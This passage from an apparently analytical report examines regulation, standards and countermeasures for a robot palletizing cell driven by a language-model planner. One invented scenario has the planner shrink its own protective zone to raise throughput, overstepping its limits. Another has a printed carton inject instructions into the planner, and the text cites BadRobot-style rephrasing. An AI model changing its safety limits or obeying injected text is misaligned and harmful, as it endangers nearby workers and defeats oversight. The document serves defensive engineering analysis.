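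Annex III contains the health and safety requirements. In the consolidated text of 29 May 2026, section 1.1.9 requires software and data critical to the machine's compliance to be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also collect evidence of "a legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software", or of a modification to the software or its configuration.

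Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences, whether intended or not, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to danger. It also requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations.

Another provision directly covers history C. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules generated by the machinery" where they could lead to hazardous situations. Operators may not make such modifications either. The planner is part of the machinery and generated a new zone setting, so the cell breached this requirement whether the change was a fault, a strategy or an accident.

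The three histories therefore all fall under one law. The amber-lamp mistake in history A is plausibly an error in the control system's logic. The carton in history B is an external influence, and the shipper's innocent handling note would also count because the rule includes unintended influences. A worker who lies to the planner to finish early may come under reasonably foreseeable misuse, because the regulation defines such misuse in terms of "readily predictable human behaviour".

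If the state of the art makes one of the requirements' objectives impossible to meet, the manufacturer must approach it as far as possible. A planner's manufacturer could invoke this by arguing that no known method makes a language model ignore every hostile sentence. But the objective is to prevent the hazardous situation, and a speed limit the planner can't change may achieve that without solving prompt injection.

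The records may also be incomplete. The duty to collect evidence should cover the zone change in history C. A separate duty requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for a year, but it applies only to software-based safety systems, and the planner is not one. After history A, the law might therefore require keeping data on speed-limiting decisions but not the camera images or the prompt that would explain the planner's command.

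### When an outside assessor is compulsory

The manufacturer has to use a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. For some products, the assessment involves a notified body, an outside organization that a member state has designated for the purpose. A notified body can't design, make or maintain the products it assesses, and its staff's pay can't depend on the results.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), outside assessment is compulsory for six categories in Annex I, Part A. Two of them concern machine learning. One covers safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other covers machinery with such systems built in, but the assessment applies only to those systems.

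A learned person detector that triggers the protective stop might fall into these categories. The palletizing planner isn't a safety component under the regulation, both because it doesn't ensure a safety function and because the machine needs it to function. A palletizing cell as such doesn't appear in Annex I, so the manufacturer can use internal production control, in which it checks the design and signs the declaration itself.

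The rules are stricter for the scanner and the safety-rated controller than for the planner. Part B of Annex I includes both devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that manufacturers can use to show compliance) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, these products too need a notified body.

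The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in operation, or also systems whose behavior came from training but is now fixed. The choice of reading could decide whether an outside assessor gets involved for a learned person detector with frozen weights. It doesn't decide this for the planner, because the planner has no safety function under either reading.

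The word "self-evolving" also matters in section 1.2.1, which says that control systems with self-evolving behavior and varying autonomy must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This requirement doesn't depend on a safety function. If the planner counts as self-evolving, changing the protective zone would be a second breach in history C, but the manufacturer would still check for it on its own.

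The company doing that checking may have made the mistake itself. Someone who assembles several machines to work as one can legally be the manufacturer, and for a robot cell that is often the integrator. In history C, the integrator might declare that a cell with its own open zone setting meets the requirements. A market surveillance authority could intervene later, but probably only after a complaint or an accident.

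Defenders of self-assessment can fairly point out that most machinery goes to market this way, that notified bodies would be overwhelmed if they had to examine every robot cell, and that outside assessment wouldn't guarantee much while there are no settled criteria for a learned planner. But a much narrower check, limited to whether the planner can change anything the speed limit depends on, wouldn't require understanding the planner's weights.

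The rules also give manufacturers an incentive not to claim the planner as a safety measure. A manufacturer that relies on the planner to slow the arm near people may make it a system that ensures a safety function, which could require assessment by a notified body. A manufacturer that doesn't claim to rely on it can avoid that assessment, even though the same planner still sets the arm's speed. This is acceptable if the speed limit is independent of the planner, because safety then doesn't depend on the planner behaving well, but it is dangerous if nobody has verified that independence.

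The European Commission can add categories to Part A of the list. The criteria include a serious inherent potential risk combined with a lack of suitable harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods of risk assessment. Planners that operate near people could plausibly meet these criteria. However, the Commission must also consider evidence such as past accidents and serious close calls, and a new kind of machine is likely to have little of it.

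A security certificate could partly fill the gap. If a machine has a certificate under a recognized EU cybersecurity scheme, authorities presume it meets sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 as far as the certificate covers them. An ordinary IEC 62443 certificate isn't automatically enough, because the scheme must be adopted under EU law. Even a recognized certificate would help more with histories B and C than with the misread lamp.

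### The AI Act after the July 2026 Omnibus

The original 2024 version of the EU's AI Act covered AI in machinery through Section A of Annex I, which applied the duties for high-risk AI directly. An AI system became high-risk by this route only if it was a safety component or itself a product, and the product needed outside assessment under its own sector's law. A palletizing cell that could go through internal production control would not have met the second condition, so the Act would not have required an outside check of its planner by this route.

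The EU then changed how the two laws relate. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amended the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and aviation safety law, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so fewer AI Act obligations apply.

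*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, concludes that a machinery manufacturer should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Machinery law covers that assessment instead. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Commission receives the power to add health and safety requirements under the Machinery Regulation for AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk.

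The change matters more for a learned person detector than for the planner, which probably wasn't high-risk to begin with. It removes the risk of two assessors reaching different conclusions about the same detector. But new requirements tied to the high-risk classification could still miss the planner, because it doesn't carry out a safety function. To include it, the EU would also have to consider what a component can make the machine do.

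### Which histories the manufacturer has to report

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for products with digital elements. Malm and colleagues describe the 2022 proposal, which required outside assessment for high-risk products but let manufacturers assess low-risk products themselves. The final act keeps a similar division. Its lists of products subject to stricter treatment include operating systems, routers and firewalls but not palletizing cells, so the cell's manufacturer could normally avoid an outside assessor under this act too.

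Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. This duty therefore depends on malice, unlike the machinery law's rule on changed settings.

History B qualifies if the manufacturer has good evidence that somebody printed the carton to manipulate planners. The shipper's innocent note doesn't qualify, although it exposes the same weakness. History C doesn't qualify either, unless an authority calls the planner a malicious actor. Nothing in the records supports doing so, and the phrase fits people and groups better than a component of the reported product.

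The act has a separate duty to report severe incidents affecting a product's security, and this one doesn't require a malicious actor. It covers incidents that harm, or could harm, a product's ability to protect the integrity of important functions. The shrunken zone plausibly fits, in which case the manufacturer would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

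The planner changed data on which the worker's protection depended, and a cautious manufacturer would report this. A manufacturer could plausibly argue, however, that the security features worked as configured and that the open setting was a safety defect. History A falls under machinery law rather than either of these duties, and machinery law has its own duty to inform authorities about products that present a risk.

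Authorities that counted only exploited vulnerabilities would therefore record the hostile carton but not the planner that changed its own limits. The next table shows the two routes for each history. The entries apply if the cell's manufacturer can use internal production control and certification under IEC 62443 is voluntary.

| History | Standards | Assessor | Evidence asked for | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
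| A: misread lamp | ISO 12100, ISO 10218, ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 | The manufacturer, with independent assessment of some safety devices | Hazard list, failure rates and tests of the speed limit | Nobody has to examine the training recordings |
| A: misread lamp | IEC 62443-3-3, 4-1 and 4-2 | A certification body, if the manufacturer hires one | Access rights, secure development and security tests | The command is authorized, so the checks pass |
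| B: printed carton | IEC 61508, clause 7.4.2.3 | An assessor whose independence depends on the SIL of the safety function | Malevolent actions considered in the hazard analysis | The security analysis is only a recommendation |
| B: printed carton | IEC 62443-3-3 and possibly prEN 50742 | A certification body or the manufacturer | Threat model and input checks | No reliable test for harmless text, and "corruption" may not fit |
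| C: shrunken zone | ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 | The manufacturer, with independent assessment of some safety devices | Protection of safety settings against unauthorized changes | The planner may have technical permission |
| C: shrunken zone | IEC 62443-3-3 and prEN 50742 | A certification body or the manufacturer | Enforced privileges, separated networks and a log of changed settings | No compulsory outside check that the planner can't reach the setting |

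## Which countermeasures follow and where they conflict

If a manufacturer finds the open zone setting before it sells the cell, safety and security engineers would both propose locking it, which prevents history C as described. Their other proposals would differ. Some of these would have no effect on a misbehaving planner, and a few would conflict with each other.

### Safety measures in the cell

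A safety engineer would start with hard limits in the safety-rated controller. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, describes such limits on an AI system's output. Conventional software can cap a value, or a physical part can keep a valve from opening too far. In histories A and B, a cap on the arm's speed works regardless of why the planner commanded a higher speed. In history C, the cell already had the cap, but the planner could change the zone where it applied. That zone therefore needs a hard limit too, such as a minimum size that covers every spot where someone might kneel to free a carton.

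Duplication doesn't protect against a shared design fault. If the integrator installed two copies of the planner and let the arm speed up only when both agreed, both would misread the amber lamp, follow the same printed text and have the same incentive to shrink the zone. *Ensuring Functional Safety in Robot Systems Development*, a white paper from the operating-system vendor QNX, recommends using different algorithms instead.

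A planner from another developer might have trained on plants where amber lamps light during jams, so it could block the command in history A. It would be less reliable in history B, because attacks on one robot model can work on others. In history C, it would have the same reason to shrink the zone if it had the same target. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a more varied arrangement, with separate language models as task planner, safety planner and judge. This arrangement helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

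The integrator would do better to use different types of sensors, for instance by adding a pressure mat beside the pallet. A mat can detect a worker whom torn cartons hide from the scanner, and printed text has no effect on it. But the engineers couldn't just multiply the two devices' failure probabilities to estimate how often both fail, since the planner's commands may cluster in conditions where both do.

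Testing the planner on recordings of jams under an amber lamp would probably expose the mistake in history A. Tests with ordinary cartons reveal little about history B. The misbehavior in history C would show up only if the planner could change the zone during the test, so the same planner would pass on a test bench where the zone setting is locked.

Functional safety also requires engineers to analyze a change to a safety function before making it. In history C, the planner modified the speed limit's protected area during production, and nobody reviewed the change. A written procedure binds only people, so the cell needs a technical barrier to enforce it.

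### Security measures in the cell

Authentication would keep an intruder's laptop from commanding the arm, but it would accept all three speed commands from the genuine planner.

Integrity checks have a similar weakness. Engineers can use a cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes when a file changes, to confirm that nobody has altered the planner's weights. In histories A and B, this check would pass because the weights are the ones the developer shipped. In history C, a check could reveal that the zone had changed if the controller compared the current zone with a copy that a person had approved. But if the controller calculated a new checksum after every permitted change, it would accept the planner's smaller zone as correct.

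Least privilege, giving each component only the access it needs, is more useful. A planner without permission to write the zone setting can't shrink the zone. Engineers could go further and let the planner choose cartons while the motion controller sets the speed. The planner would then send no speed command in history A or B, but the cell would lose whatever output the planner gains by adjusting the speed.

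Segmentation would remove the network route from the planner to the zone setting. The IEC's 2023 machinery specification covers this kind of route, since its scope includes weaknesses of the safety-related control system that a threat can exploit indirectly through other parts of the machine. Segmentation can't close the route in history B, because the planner needs its camera.

An input filter could look for instructions in the camera image and remove them before the planner reads them, but it would miss wording it doesn't recognize as an instruction. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a method in the BadRobot attack that rephrases a harmful request to sound ordinary. "Priority goods, handle at full speed" would sound ordinary on a carton. In history C, the filter would have nothing to remove, because the planner found the useful setting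 in its own records.

A monitor might raise an alert when the zone changes, but if the speed command follows a second later, no person can respond in time. The monitor would then have to slow or stop the arm itself, and safety engineers would want to know how often it would do so by mistake.

### Safety cases without a friendly environment

*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) describes how to revise safety work to account for attackers. The method starts from a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, and examines how security affects each claim. The hazards stay the same, but their likelihood may change because engineers are "no longer dealing with a benevolent threat model."

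In the cell, the safety case might claim that the zone covers the area where workers clear jams, with a drawing from the day of installation as evidence. The drawing is good evidence if the zone stays as drawn. A reviewer who considered attackers would also ask who or what could change the zone afterwards, and would find the open setting without any theory of the planner's motives.

Bloomfield and colleagues split the main claim into two parts, that the device is adequate now and that it will remain so. They warn that security controls weaken as attackers and technology improve, which may shorten the useful life of installed equipment.

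They also warn that security issues can undermine the independence of safety barriers. Dust may affect two scanners with the same password independently, but someone who knows the password can compromise both. Their example of a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump shows how a safety case would change, but doesn't test whether the revised case prevents accidents.

The UK's protective security authority, NPSA, supports this principle. Its *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case that ignores security "incomplete and unconvincing". But *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), finds little guidance on how to structure an argument that covers both safety and security.

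### Whether safety engineers can assume that security works

IEC TR 63069 separates security work from safety work more sharply. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, quotes its first guiding principle: security countermeasures should protect safety functions from threats, and engineers should evaluate those functions on "the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures". The report calls the area where all relevant countermeasures are in place and effective the "security environment".

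This lets the safety engineer calculate the speed limit's reliability without becoming a security specialist, while the security engineer is responsible for access to it. But in history C, the assumption that only authorized people can change the zone was false from the day of installation, and the safety engineer could still rely on it, calculate an excellent failure rate and approve the cell.

Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, makes the general objection that nothing in the text he reviewed requires anyone to check whether the security analysis is complete. He prefers the approach of ETSI, a European standards body, which ties the security environment to an explicit list of threats and threat agents. A safety engineer can read such a list and see what is missing, but for the cell, someone would still have to think to include the planner.

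Security measures can also harm safety functions, and a strict division of labor between safety and security engineers makes this harder to notice. Squair (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, asks how security engineers can know which countermeasures are harmful if safety engineers ignore security. Ladkin replied a few months before the report was published that its drafters had ignored such interactions. The published report does include a section on trade-off analysis, according to the IEC's table of contents.

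Suppose a security engineer adds a check to every message from the scanner, which delays the signal by a tenth of a second. An arm moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 15 centimetres before it starts to slow down, so the zone has to grow by at least that much. The safety engineer, who alone knows how the zone was sized, won't know about the delay unless the two teams talk. IEC 62443-3-3, a security standard, requires that security measures not adversely affect essential functions, including safety functions, unless a risk assessment supports it.

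### Rapid patches for validated software

Safety engineers prefer to leave validated software alone because any change can invalidate their evidence, while security engineers want to patch it before attackers exploit a known flaw. In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield describe this as a change to the "traditional engineering tempo".

Suppose someone publishes a sentence that makes this planner run the arm at full speed. The developer retrains the planner in four days, but validating it for the cell takes six weeks. The plant can either install the new version before it is validated or keep the old one for those six weeks, during which anyone who can print the sentence can influence the arm's speed.

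Retraining makes the choice harder than it is for ordinary software, where engineers can show relatively easily that a fix doesn't affect the rest of the program. Adelard warns that engineers should expect retraining to introduce new errors as well as correct old ones.

The repair therefore reopens both the safety assessment, which must test jams and lamps again, and the security assessment, which must try old and new attacks. In *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) similarly propose reassessing the safety assumptions for AI in cars after updates to either the model or the system's configuration. A changed zone would count as a configuration update, even though history C involved no new software.

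The plant can avoid most of this conflict if its safety case relies on the speed limit and not on the planner. It can then install the patch quickly, because the limit would still apply if the patch introduced a new mistake in the planner. If there is doubt about the limit, the plant can accept some lost output and hold the arm at 0.25 metres per second until validation is complete.

If the flaw is in the safety-rated controller, a rushed patch could disable the speed limit, while a delay would leave the limit open to attack. Engineers can reduce the number of such patches by keeping the controller's software small and off the planner's network.

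The conflict also returns if the planner and the safety function share a computer. In *No safety without cyber security*, microkerneldude (2020) argues that the operating system separating them must be as highly assured as the critical components, because anyone who compromises it can bypass the separation. The blog promotes a particular secure operating-system kernel. A palletizing cell has room for two computers, so running the planner and the safety function separately is probably easier.

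### A stop that an attacker wants

A robot arm is usually safest when stopped, so safety engineers make stops easy to trigger. This also makes it easy for an attacker to cost the plant money by triggering them. In an example from the University of York, an attacker who sends false data to an automated vehicle's planner could trigger the emergency brake at a chosen moment, such as when the vehicle is in the middle of a junction.

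A palletizing arm is less dangerous when it stops, but a stopped arm might still pin a worker's hand or hold a heavy carton over someone's head. Many stops also require someone to enter the cell to check and restart the arm, so false stops bring workers close to it more often. A supervisor who has dealt with ten false stops in a shift may be tempted to bypass the scanner.

More stops can also make history C more likely, because a more sensitive scanner would make a smaller zone more useful to the planner. An engineer should therefore lock the zone setting before tightening the speed limit. The plant could also stop counting protective slowdowns against the throughput target.

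Engineers can reduce the conflict with a graduated response. QNX gives the example of an arm that slows from 2 to 0.5 metres per second when a worker comes within a metre. In the cell, a suspicious command could trigger the slower speed, and the arm would stop completely only when a person is within reach. An attacker could still reduce the plant's output but would cause fewer restarts.

Anyone beside the pallet should be able to press the emergency stop without a password, but restarting the arm or changing the zone can require authentication. Bloomfield and colleagues expect some trade-offs between security controls and the reliability and availability that safety needs, and this is one of the easier ones to resolve.

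### Limits that the planner can't write to

Whether the plant classifies the misbehavior as a fault, an attack or a control incident, the planner must be unable to change the speed and zone limits, and the equipment that enforces them must not rely on the planner's reports.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If the safety-rated controller slowed the arm only when the planner reported a person, it would fail in history A, where the planner treats the cell as empty. Adelard has a similar concern about monitors that watch an AI system's internal state or confidence. Such monitors are almost always part of the AI component or depend on its outputs, so many of the same doubts apply to them.

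Adelard also doubts that engineers can demonstrate independence for a highly autonomous system, because they would have to identify all its possible actions. In the cell, they can make the task smaller by instead listing the routes to the safety function, such as network connections, shared computers and people who act on the planner's advice. If changing the zone requires a key switch at the cell, the engineers don't have to predict every command the planner might send.

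The planner can still affect safety in one physical way. It decides where cartons go, and a tall stack could hide a worker from the scanner. To guard against this, the safety-rated controller would have to treat any zone the scanner can't see as occupied, which would cause more slowdowns.

Fixed limits also reduce output in normal operation, because a zone large enough for every type of pallet will sometimes slow the arm when nobody is in danger. Adelard accepts a similar trade-off, in which tighter limits are easier to monitor but remove some of the benefit of using AI. It adds that bounded outputs alone don't justify using an AI system, because a random number generator could satisfy the same bounds. So the manufacturer still has a reason to correct the mistake about the amber lamp.

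### Tests of runtime limits

Researchers have built software that checks a learned planner's commands while the robot is running. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Pappas and Hassani, 2025) tests RoboGuard, which checks whole plans. A separate language model, shielded from malicious prompts, applies general safety rules to the robot's current surroundings and writes the resulting rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, such as "never exceed 0.25 metres per second while a person is near the pallet." Another program then changes any plan that breaks these rules, keeping as much of the user's request as possible.

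In simulated and real-world experiments with worst-case jailbreaks, RoboGuard cut the execution of unsafe plans from over 92% to below 3%, without reducing performance on safe plans. Even so, 3% would be six times the 0.5% failure rate assumed earlier for the speed limit. The experiments tested jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence about histories A and C. RoboGuard would need data showing that a worker was present in history A, and it would need a rule about zone settings in history C.

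Other limits correct individual movements. Many use a control barrier function, a formula *h* that is zero or positive as long as the robot is safe. For the arm, *h* could be the distance to the nearest person minus half a metre. The filter chooses the movement closest to the planner's command that satisfies

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

where *α* sets how cautious the filter is. If *α* is 1 per second and the worker is one metre away, *h* is 0.5, so the arm may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. At half a metre from the worker, *h* is zero and the arm can't come any closer.

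*VLSA* (2025) reports that a filter of this type, AEGIS, made a vision-language-action model safer and more successful in cluttered scenes, where collisions had been making its tasks fail. With the filter, the model also finished in the fewest time steps of the methods compared. So a limit doesn't always reduce output, though the gain would probably be smaller in a cell with few obstacles.

The filter still needs the person's position. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters given the obstacles' true positions with filters that relied on camera images and language, using the same 50 scenes for each task. Both kinds reduced collisions, but the filters given true positions were more reliable, and the camera-based filters still had high collision rates on a grabbing task and a wiping task. Results with true positions therefore overstate the protection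 a camera-based filter would give a worker.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) locates obstacles using the planner's attention, the internal values that show which parts of an image influence its output. This saves computation, but the filter then depends on the planner it is meant to restrain. If the planner's attention does not register the kneeling worker, the filter could miss the worker too.

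Movement filters also miss harms other than imminent collisions. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* points out that two such filters correct the current action without revising the whole plan. A planner could build an unstable stack through individually safe movements, and the stack could fall on someone an hour later. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* assigns commands that are dangerous because of their context to a separate layer of protection. For example, an arm could place a leaking container of solvent beside a heater without touching anyone.

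### Countermeasures against the three histories

The entries in this table are judgments about the invented cell, made as if each measure were the only change to the cell as described.

| Countermeasure | A: misread lamp | B: printed carton | C: shrunken zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit with a zone the planner can't change | Protects the worker if the scanner detects them | Protects the worker if the scanner detects them | Prevents the zone change |
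| Second copy of the same planner | No help | No help | No help |
| Planner from another developer, with a veto | May block the command | Uncertain, because attacks can transfer | Little help if it has the same target |
| Validation | Finds the mistake if the tests include jams under amber lamps | Covers only the wordings tested | Finds the problem only if the planner can change the zone during the test |
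| Controlled modification | No help with the original mistake | No help with the original weakness | Works if equipment enforces the procedure |
| Authentication | Accepts the command | Accepts the command | Accepts the command |
| Least privilege | Works only if the planner can't set the speed | Works only if the planner can't set the speed | Works if the planner can't write the zone setting |
| Network segmentation | No help | No help, because the camera is still a route | Works if it removes the route to the setting |
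| Integrity checks | Pass, because the weights are genuine | Pass, because nobody altered the software | Detect the change if a person approved the reference copy |
| Input filtering | No help | Partial | No help |
| Monitoring | Unlikely to notice without data on the worker | Unlikely to notice without data on the worker | May notice the zone change |
| Retraining or patching | May correct the mistake but requires new tests | May block known wordings but requires new tests | May reduce the tendency or shift it to another setting |
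| Collision filter with its own sensors | Protects the worker if it detects them | Protects the worker if it detects them | Protects the worker if the planner can't change the filter's limits |
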